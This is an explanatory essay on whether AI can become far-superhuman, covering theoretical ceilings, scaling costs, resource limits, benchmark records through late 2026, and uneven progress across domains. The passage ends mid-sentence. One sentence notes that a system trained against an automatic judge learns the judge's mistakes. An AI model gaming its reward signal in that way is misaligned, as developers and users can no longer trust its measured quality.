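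To improve on the answers of a more capable AI, a person has to know when they are wrong. Suppose that an AI answers 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and an expert 70 percent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 79 percent of the time, so the expert can improve on the AI's results only by judging which of them is right more accurately than that. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99 percent, it is right in about 98 percent of disagreements, and even a very good expert will do best to accept its answers.

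People often ignore algorithms that predict better than they do. Behavioral Scientist's *Don’t Touch the Computer* recounts an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which volunteers predicted how well business students would do. The volunteers had already seen that an algorithm was far better at this, but they generally ignored it and did worse as a result. Training could presumably reduce this failure of discipline, but the expert in the example would still have no reason to overrule the 99 percent AI unless the expert had information that the AI lacked.

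The best reason to expect people to remain useful is that they can have information the AI lacks. A doctor in the room, for example, can smell alcohol on a patient who denies drinking. This advantage lasts only as long as the AI has no access to the same information. UX Tigers, a blog about user experience design, gives a practitioner's opinion that human involvement still often improves the results of current systems but worsens them on a growing number of tasks.

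In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2022) identified three advantages that an AI system acting on its own would have over a person with an AI tool of equal ability. Developers might not be able to make an equivalent tool, an AI that does the whole job can fit every step to the final goal, and using a tool is clumsier than using one's own mind. She thinks the last matters mostly for brief, fast tasks, since someone making a large investment can easily spare a minute to find a calculator. So people with tools might keep up for a long time in slow, important work such as advanced science. But this depends on the person still being able to direct the work sensibly, which becomes harder as the tool does more of the thinking.

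AI can also improve people by teaching them. *How much can AI improve human performance* describes Gaessler and Piezunka's research on using chess computers as training partners. Their work supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human ability is not fixed. But chess players have had superhuman training partners for decades, and the computers still play far better than people.

### Universal explainers

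The physicist David Deutsch gives a different argument for a ceiling. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. Any computer with a small set of basic operations can run every program that any other computer can run, if it has enough memory and time, and Deutsch thinks human thought is universal in a similar way. If so, a machine could differ from a human mind only in speed and memory, and people can add to their own speed and memory by using computers. Anyone who supposes that some minds could grasp what people never could, he argues, must also suppose that part of the world has no explanation.

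Chalmers's AI++ would be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. If that means having thoughts we could never follow, and Deutsch is right, then AI++ is impossible. But Deutsch has not proved that human thought is universal. An explanation might have thousands of parts that a mind must consider all at once, and it is unclear whether notebooks and diagrams would always let a person work through it piece by piece.

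Even if they would, it wouldn't follow that AI must stay near the human level, because speed and memory alone could take it very far. DeepMind's definition requires about 200,000 person-years of skilled work in roughly one year. Twenty ordinary human-quality minds, each running 10,000 times as fast as a brain and forgetting nothing, would do that much thinking in a year. They would have fewer points of view than 20,000 people but would also need far less coordination. They might not do well at tasks that depend on slow experiments, but it is hard to see why they would fail to meet the definition in mathematics, software or legal analysis.

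Similarly, two computers that can run the same programs can differ greatly in capability. An old machine that performs a million operations a second can, in principle, run any program that a modern supercomputer can. But if the supercomputer performs a billion billion operations a second and finishes a program in an hour, the old machine would need more than 100 million years.

Using computers to add speed, as Deutsch proposes, doesn't close this gap. A faster computer doesn't make a chemist think faster. To get the benefit, she has to hand the thinking over to the computer, which again raises the question of whether she still adds anything.

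### Intelligence without a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the writer Kevin Kelly also noted that universal computation assumes unlimited time and memory, and inferred that minds made of silicon would think differently from minds made of living tissue. Kelly thinks that intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately, and that "smarter than humans" therefore has no meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. He adds an engineer's rule that no design can be the best at everything. All machines together now beat an individual person at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

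The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is specialised to a situation. A human mind suits a human body and upbringing, as an octopus's mind suits an octopus. In support, he cited the "no free lunch" theorem that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. He also thought that circumstances limit what a brain can achieve, so a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little. As evidence, he noted that most people with exceptionally high IQs accomplish nothing exceptional.

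The theorem is correct, but it gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those in which past observations don't help predict the future and a chemist's predictions would be no better than chance. Real tasks share a lot of structure, and methods that exploit it do better on nearly all of them. The average score that AIXI maximises similarly avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving more weight to simpler tasks.

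A comparison also doesn't require a single scale. The AI Futures Project cites a half-serious 2017 paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which used the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size is hard to define too, since a long, thin snake may be larger than a person by length but smaller by weight. But a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible measure. Similarly, if one system does better than another at every task on a long and varied list, we can say it is more capable without a formula for general intelligence. DeepMind's definition takes this approach and doesn't combine the tasks into one score.

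Kelly's remark about machines may even support the opposing view. AI Impacts' definition of superhuman AI covers sets of systems, so a collection of specialised programs could meet it, just as cranes, cars and lathes together outperform a human body. A general system can also use specialised ones, much as today's language models run other programs.

If Kelly and Chollet are right about the variety of minds, forecasters should expect AI to have an odd mix of strengths, and should distrust any graph with "intelligence" on its vertical axis. But this variety would not show that people are near the limit of any particular ability. Kelly separately asks why people could not already be at the maximum, given that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be finite. His question is fair, but a finite limit could still be far above human ability.

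### What mathematics and physics rule out

Mathematicians have proved that intelligence has some limits. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for basic arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, then some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from it. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

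These results apply to people as well as to machines. For example, nobody knows whether a program that tests odd numbers one after another, and stops if it finds one equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, would ever stop. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians escape Gödel's limit because they can see that the unprovable statement is true. But a mathematician can see this only if she knows that the axioms are consistent, and for a complicated enough system she doesn't. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would show that machines can't do everything people do, which doesn't imply that the limit on ability is just above the human level.

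Other limits concern time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, though nobody has proved it. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible trips, and with more cities there are soon too many for any computer to check.

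But NP-hardness only describes a problem's hardest cases. Typical cases can still be easy to solve, and good approximations easy to find. Applegate and colleagues (2009) proved that a route through 85,900 points in a chip-design problem was the shortest possible, and ordinary software routinely finds routes within a few percent of the best, which is close enough for a delivery company. NP-hardness also limits human dispatchers, who plan worse routes than the software does. To argue that it keeps AI near human ability, someone would have to show that people already get about as close to the best answer as any feasible method could. That may be true for some problems, but it doesn't follow from their being NP-hard.

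Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, applied a proof of this kind to AI itself. They imagined an engineer who receives examples of human behaviour in various situations and must produce a program that matches this behaviour slightly better than chance. They proved that, given some standard assumptions about hard problems, no practical method of learning from examples can guarantee such a program, and concluded that human-like AI is out of reach for these methods. If their conclusion were right, AI would not match human ability, let alone far exceed it.

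Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the examples. It covers a very broad class of possible patterns of behaviour and shows that no method can learn all of them. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and the proof doesn't show that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy added that any repair would need an exact definition of "human-like" and would have to account for the biases that make each learning method better at some patterns than others. Language models also predict what people write far better than chance, so at least that part of human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is only a small part of thought, but their theorem doesn't show that the rest of thought in particular is unlearnable.

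Limits on prediction are a stronger reason to expect a ceiling. Grace points out that in chaotic systems small errors grow until they swamp a forecast, so AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people do. Suppose the errors in some system double every two days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times as accurately would extend the useful forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, while thinking a thousand times as hard about the old measurements might not extend it at all. Where economies, wars or diseases behave like this, extra intelligence will help mainly by finding better things to measure. How many important tasks are like this is an empirical question.

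Physics also limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support, but this limit doesn't cap AI at the human level. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that limit would allow about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities. Even if each of these operations erased a thousand bits, 20 watts could in principle support thousands of times as much computation. Data centres also use millions of times as much power as a brain. However, nobody knows how to build computers anywhere near Landauer's limit, and more computation doesn't guarantee better answers.

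### The success of groups

Grace's most distinctive objection is that people's success depends on much more than individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Nearly all of his advantage comes from discoveries that other people shared and accumulated over thousands of years, and from institutions that coordinate millions of strangers. Today's geniuses live much like everyone else. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence without a culture achieves almost nothing, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

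This matters most for forecasts in which one slightly superhuman AI gets far ahead of everyone else. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, working on it. Grace argues that expecting an AI somewhat more intelligent than one person to produce better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Similarly, someone twice as clever as everyone else can buy a larger share of existing technology but doesn't get technology that is twice as good.

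If she is right, a single system just above the human level would not count as far-superhuman. But the factor of a hundred thousand is a number of workers, and developers can copy AI systems. The question therefore becomes how well many AIs work together rather than how intelligent one of them is. The experiments with teams of agents gave mixed results on this.

AI systems also start with much of the culture that Alice lacked, because they learn from what people have written. Grace's best guess is that they will easily do better than people at drawing on humanity's accumulated information and at coordinating, which would give them an even greater advantage than comparing individual minds suggests. She is less sure about knowledge that nobody wrote down. People pick up habits by working beside one another, and a factory's owner benefits from solutions built into it by engineers the owner never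 met. An AI chemist that had read every journal might still not know why the technicians in one laboratory always let a mixture stand overnight. If the laboratory let it work there, it could learn the reason, and then every copy of it could know the reason too.

The laboratory might also refuse an AI access. Much of a person's effectiveness comes from being employed, trusted, paid and legally able to sign a contract, and people may not grant all of this to AI. Such a refusal would directly limit an AI's power, but it would limit its capability only where the AI needs the access to learn. In drug research, that could be most of the process of turning a promising molecule into a medicine that works.

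## The argument that progress will stall

Even if an AI could in principle be far better than the best human chemist, developers may never build one. They could run short of training text, chips, electricity or money, or their methods could stop improving. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus doubt that these methods will work. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, accepts that they work but expects further gains to become too expensive.

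### Doubts about the method

LeCun won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that language models seem smart because they handle words well, but are helpless in the physical world. He thinks a capable system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next from the present state of the world and a possible action. The system can then predict the results of different actions before it takes one. A language model mostly learns what people write. If someone asks it about heating a mixture, it predicts what a chemist would say, which helps less when no chemist has written about anything similar.

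LeCun has held this view through several generations of models. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him in May 2025 as saying that scaling up language models alone will not produce human-level AI. According to NYU's (2026) summary of a newspaper interview, he warned in January 2026 that the industry's emphasis on language models risked stalling the development of genuinely intelligent systems.

He predicts that one method will stall below the human level, but he expects other methods to succeed eventually. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models. He thinks that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human intelligence.

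This prediction is hard to test because developers keep adding to the method. Genewein and colleagues think today's systems may develop fairly smoothly into human-level AI through such additions, but they can't rule out that some faults will require a new start. One possible fault arises when a model learns to act from records of other people's actions. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug because a test came back positive, but the record leaves out the test. A model trained on such records learns that patients who get the drug usually have the illness. If it then prescribes the drug on a guess, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient is ill. More records of the same kind would not fix this, though practice with real consequences might. Genewein and colleagues note that newer models have improved somewhat on all the faults they list.

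Marcus's main complaint is that neural networks are unreliable. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), his essay for the magazine Nautilus, argued that they suit rough pattern-matching but not tasks where errors have serious consequences, and that developers should combine them with explicit rules and symbols. In August 2025 he criticised OpenAI's GPT-5 on similar grounds, arguing that such systems still fail on cases unlike their training data.

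Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To succeed nine times in ten, the AI would have to make about a tenth as many errors per step. A task of 1,000 steps would require another tenfold reduction. But this calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Programmers often make mistakes and still finish long projects, because tests reveal many of them. Unreliability should therefore hold AI back most in work where mistakes stay hidden for a long time, such as choosing which disease to study.

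### Why equal gains cost more each time

Ord's argument concerns a regularity that developers themselves rely on. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues measured how a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls as developers use more computing power in training. They found a power law:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Multiplying compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. A 10 percent reduction takes about eight times as much compute:

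(1 / 0.9)^(1 / 0.05) = (1 / 0.9)²⁰ ≈ 8.2

Each 10 percent reduction multiplies the computing required by 8.2. If a training run costs $100 million, the first reduction requires a run that costs about $820 million, the second $6.8 billion and the third $56 billion, unless computing gets cheaper or methods improve.

A power law alone does not cause a stall. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10 percent reduction in loss takes about eleven months, and so does the next one. If compute grows only fourfold a year because investment has stopped rising, each reduction takes a year and a half. If only hardware improves, at 1.5-fold a year, each reduction takes more than five years.

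The law also doesn't measure how much more capable a model becomes when its loss falls by 10 percent. Loss is an average over every word in a text, and most words are easy to predict. The same small improvement could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation or from finding the decisive step in a proof. Kaplan and colleagues studied models far smaller than today's, so their exponent is only a rough guide.

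Since late 2024, much of AI's progress has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on each answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the two using published results for OpenAI's models. He found that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that training a model to predict text corrects it at every word, while reinforcement learning may give it only one score after thousands of words.

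Increases of that size were affordable when companies spent very little on reinforcement learning. Once it takes up half of the training budget, another 10,000-fold increase would multiply the whole budget by about 5,000. At the fourfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs, the budget would take about six years to grow that much. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), a summary of the paper, Ord added that growth in the computing power used for text prediction had also stalled. He concluded that more of the remaining progress would have to come from longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the system.

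*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, replies that Ord's framing is useful, but that there is little data on reinforcement learning and the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year. At those rates, an answer that costs 100 times too much today would become affordable in roughly two to three years. Offsetting another hundredfold increase in cost would take another two to three years, so falling prices repeatedly postpone Ord's problem without removing it.

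High prices also limit some uses more than others. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a $100,000 answer could be worth buying if it solved an open research problem. Few people would pay that much for help with an email, but a drug company would pay it for a molecule that worked. Rising costs may therefore slow the spread of AI well before they limit what the best systems can do.

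In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also noted that reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills that developers can score and care enough about to train, so benchmark results have become less representative of other skills.

### Text, chips, electricity and money

In the first version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and moved the estimated date to between 2026 and 2032. Meta's Llama 3, a large model from 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which left room for a twentyfold increase.

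Models can write more training text themselves, but careless training on it makes later models worse. Each model's output leaves out some of the rarer things in its training data, so they are missing from what a successor learns from. It works better to improve the material before training on it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go and chess this way. Its network suggested moves, a search found better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those straight away, which gave the next search a better starting point.

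A language model can attempt a proof many times and learn from the attempts that a proof checker accepts. This requires a reliable test, and for many questions in drug design the only reliable test is a trial in patients. So developers can now generate almost unlimited practice material for mathematics but still have little for tasks that call for judgement.

Developers cannot generate chips in the same way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added to the world's stock each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Genewein and colleagues' figures for cheaper hardware and larger investment imply that it grows 3.75-fold a year. If the lower figure is right and algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about 7.5-fold a year rather than tenfold, or 420-fold over three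 years rather than a thousandfold. But because of the power law, each 10 percent reduction in loss would take only about seven weeks longer.

Memory may be scarcer than computing speed. To produce each word, a chip has to fetch the model's stored values from memory, and as models grow, the chip can spend more time waiting for data than calculating. A very large model also has to be spread across many chips with fast connections between them. According to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, companies can already train larger models than most of their hardware can run efficiently. Its author expects the next increase in model size from Google and Anthropic in late 2026 or early 2027, and thinks comparable Nvidia hardware will not be available in quantity until about 2029. If this is right, progress will come in jumps, and the pauses between hardware generations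 could look like a stall.

The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would roughly double their use by 2030. A simple projection shows when electricity could limit AI's growth. Suppose that AI now uses 100 terawatt-hours a year, that computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. AI would then need about 1,800 terawatt-hours a year in five years, or 6 percent of what the world generates today. In ten years it would need 33,000, about as much as the whole world generates now. Building enough power stations for the first five years would be difficult but imaginable, but growth in computing would almost certainly have to slow during the next five.

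Money could disappear faster than AI's other inputs. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the four companies' planned investment 77 percent above the previous year's. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) suggest that the two leading AI developers together take in revenue at a rate of about $135 billion a year. The investment and revenue figures are not directly comparable, since the four companies also build data centres for other purposes and use them for years. But investors are counting on much more revenue than AI brings in now.

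AI revenue has grown quickly so far. OpenAI's reached a little over $20 billion in 2025, and it has grown faster than spending on AI. But if investment kept rising by 77 percent a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, about 6 percent of the world economy's current annual output. Data centres and power stations take years to build, but investors who lose confidence can cancel planned ones within weeks.

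Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recently spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for such limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. They said that they were not confident in this conclusion and that their understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the assessment "is missing too much". Even if METR is right, 12 months covers only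 the beginning of the period in which Ord expects a slowdown.

### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. The record score has risen by 48 points since early 2023.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
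| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The record rose by nine to ten points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and by about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. Epoch AI revises its estimates, so a difference of a few points means little. For example, Lee gave Astra 166 rather than 169 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend but call it "just one data point". Nobody knows whether a point near 170 represents as much progress as a point near 130.

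METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The estimate depends partly on unreleased models, and the blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that results from public models alone could also fit a steady pace with a single jump.

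METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At a 50 percent success rate, METR's estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. In spring 2026, the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because the test has too few tasks of that length.

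The exact figures depend heavily on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and the estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most at the time, and that many were the kinds of cybersecurity and machine-learning problems that companies train their models to solve.

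*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the growth before 2025 less impressive than it looked. It doesn't explain away the later growth, which was on tasks that do get harder for AI as they get longer.

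A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most jobs, so Marcus's complaint matters here. If an AI fails at a constant rate as it works, a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent success corresponds to about 14 minutes at 99 percent. METR does not measure the 99 percent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks. It expects a similar trend there, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. But METR acknowledges in a separate note (METR, 2026) that the 80 percent figure is not fully independent, because one simple curve produces both. The similar growth rates are therefore weaker evidence about reliability than they seem.

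METR extended its test in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that progress was rapid and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the exponential trend continued for some abilities, even on much longer tasks. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

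Records of real work also show progress, though at a lower level than on METR's test. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13 percent to 35 percent. Agents in October did better on these longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from similar data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening at 80 percent success. He may well be right, but progress did not stall in 2026 even on OpenAI's own tasks.

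FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored about 98 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The rise is strong evidence that AI has improved at mathematics, although the correction means the two scores come from slightly different tests. The test can no longer show whether progress continues, because scores would stay near 100 percent whether AI stalled or kept improving.

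### Earlier walls

People have announced the end of this progress several times. GPT-4 appeared a year after Marcus's 2022 essay and was much more capable than its predecessors, so anyone who read the essay's title as a forecast of general capability was badly wrong. Marcus can fairly reply that his essay was about reliability, and that models still generate false statements that sound confident.

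In late 2024, doubts about scaling came from inside the AI industry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from that winter, says that many observers decided model scaling was over, and calls that conclusion premature.

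Later data suggest that Sutskever was largely right about text prediction and that this mattered less than people expected. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text before any further training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, finds little difference in prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, therefore came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Prediction has again improved greatly since GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that OpenAI's method of measurement produced this pattern, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

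GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and they began to talk of a plateau again. Over the next 15 months, the record score on Epoch AI's index rose by 24 points, half of the total gain since GPT-4.

A more precise forecast of a slowdown has not yet been settled. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power. It may already do so, since the later stages of training now use about as much computing power as text prediction. Published measures showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the renewed gains in text prediction may have hidden one, and the forecast period runs through 2027.

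These failed predictions are weak evidence that progress will continue, because any trend that eventually ends will first outlast many predictions of its end. Processor clock speeds, for example, rose for decades and then levelled off around 2004 because of heat, a problem engineers had long understood. Computers still got faster because manufacturers put several processors on each chip, but only programs that could divide their work gained the full benefit. AI developers made a similar switch when text prediction stopped improving, and again some tasks gained much more than others.

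### The level at which progress stalls

The consequences of a stall would depend heavily on when it came. If AI stopped below the human level, as LeCun expects of language models, people would still have to direct most work. In drug design, for example, AI would read the literature and propose molecules, and chemists would decide which ones deserved a trial. AI would still be far better than any person at some kinds of mathematics, and it would become cheaper every year as long as hardware and algorithms improved.

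If progress stopped at about the human level, AI might still become far superhuman at tasks where many cheap copies can outperform large groups of experts. A stall well above the human level would limit how far ahead AI could get, but it would not prevent far-superhuman AI.

Ord's argument is about how much compute each improvement requires, so it bears more on when AI will reach a given level than on how capable it can become. Suppose that far-superhuman AI requires ten more 10 percent reductions in loss, a number chosen only for illustration. These would take nine years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, 15 years without growth in investment, and more than 50 years with improvements in hardware alone. Someone making plans for the 2030s could reasonably treat the last case as a stall, even though AI would improve a little every year. But researchers would also have decades to find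 a better method.

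## The argument that AI will be far ahead only in some domains

Progress could also stop in some kinds of work while it continues in others. AI might prove theorems that no mathematician could and still be no better than a good chemist at choosing which molecule to test in patients. Today's systems are already uneven, or "jagged", in this way. People who expect the unevenness to last usually cite how developers train AI or how long it takes to learn from the physical world.

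### Tasks with a score

Reinforcement learning works only where something can produce a score. A machine can score a computer program by running tests on it. If each run takes a minute and a developer has 10,000 machines, the system gets more than five billion scores in a year. A drug company that finishes 50 trials a year gets 50 scores, and each reflects many decisions from years earlier, so the company can't easily tell which ones made the drug succeed or fail.

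Tasks that people judge by taste fall in between. Readers can say which of two short stories they prefer, and developers can train a second network to imitate those choices and act as an automatic judge. But a system that trains against such a judge for long enough tends to learn the judge's mistakes too. Readers also can't reward improvements they don't notice. The system could still become somewhat better at writing than its readers, because most people can recognise a better story than they could write.

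According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and it provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The foundation finds the need for prior knowledge strange, because people can reason about things they know little about. It also thinks "jagged" is an imprecise description of models whose abilities are tied to what developers trained them on. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, so the foundation expects AI to master new fields in the order that companies find it profitable.

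The paper counts drug discovery among the highly automatable sciences because it deals with mechanisms. That is plausible for the parts that a laboratory can test quickly, such as whether a molecule binds to a protein. Finding out whether the molecule helps patients takes much longer. If the quick tests are poor predictors of whether a molecule helps patients, AI could become superhuman at finding molecules that pass them but remain mediocre at finding medicines.

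*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late 2023 essay from Understanding AI, argues that knowledge is the limit instead. A physics student who reaches the edge of the field after 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading another 180, because they contain little that is new to her. The essay predicts that AI will level off near the human level on many tasks for the same reason. It also argues that, unlike computing power, knowledge is often specific to a field, so knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design rockets. Since rocket companies know most about rockets, they or their partners would build the best AI for rockets, and the world would get many specialised systems instead of one that is best at everything.

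Later events have partly contradicted this. General-purpose models have improved at many things at once, and in fields where answers can be checked, including research mathematics, they have gone beyond what was in the textbooks. The point about private knowledge has held up better. A model trained on public text can't explain why a company abandoned a promising drug in 2015 unless the company provides the reason.

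### The time that experiments take

Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament. An inventor who thought a hundred times as fast would still have had to wait for each one to burn out. If *p* is the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, and AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

For a project that would take people ten years, the results are as follows.

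| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | New duration | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.0 | 5 years | 2 |
| 90 percent | 9.2 | 13 months | 10 |
| 99 percent | 50 | 10 weeks | 100 |

Under Google DeepMind's definition, ASI must work about ten times as fast as a large group of experts. If experiments take up half the schedule, faster thinking alone cannot achieve that speed. AI would also have to use fewer experiments or run them faster.

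It might well manage that. If better planning halved the experiments in the first project in the table, the ten years would shrink to about two and a half. AI could also run tests side by side. At one a week, Edison's 1,600 tests would take 30 years one after another but only 16 weeks on a hundred benches, if no test depended on another's result. Bostrom also suggested in an interview with Understanding AI that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that work even if some measurements are wrong, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. This is a good reply for engineering, where the designer can choose among many structures. It helps less in medicine, because a drug has to work in a human body that the chemist can't redesign.

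Genewein and colleagues call this limit the "Embodied Bottleneck". AI may propose new laws of physics or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but it can confirm them only as fast as chemicals react and objects move. Simulation can't always replace the experiment, since organisms and weather are too complex to simulate precisely for long. But people face the same delays, and the bottleneck reduces only AI's advantage in speed. An AI that waits three years for a trial may still have designed a much better trial than people would.

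### Laboratories and robots

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI's book knowledge is useful in practical laboratory work. Leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught the participants any methods beyond safety or told them which materials they needed.

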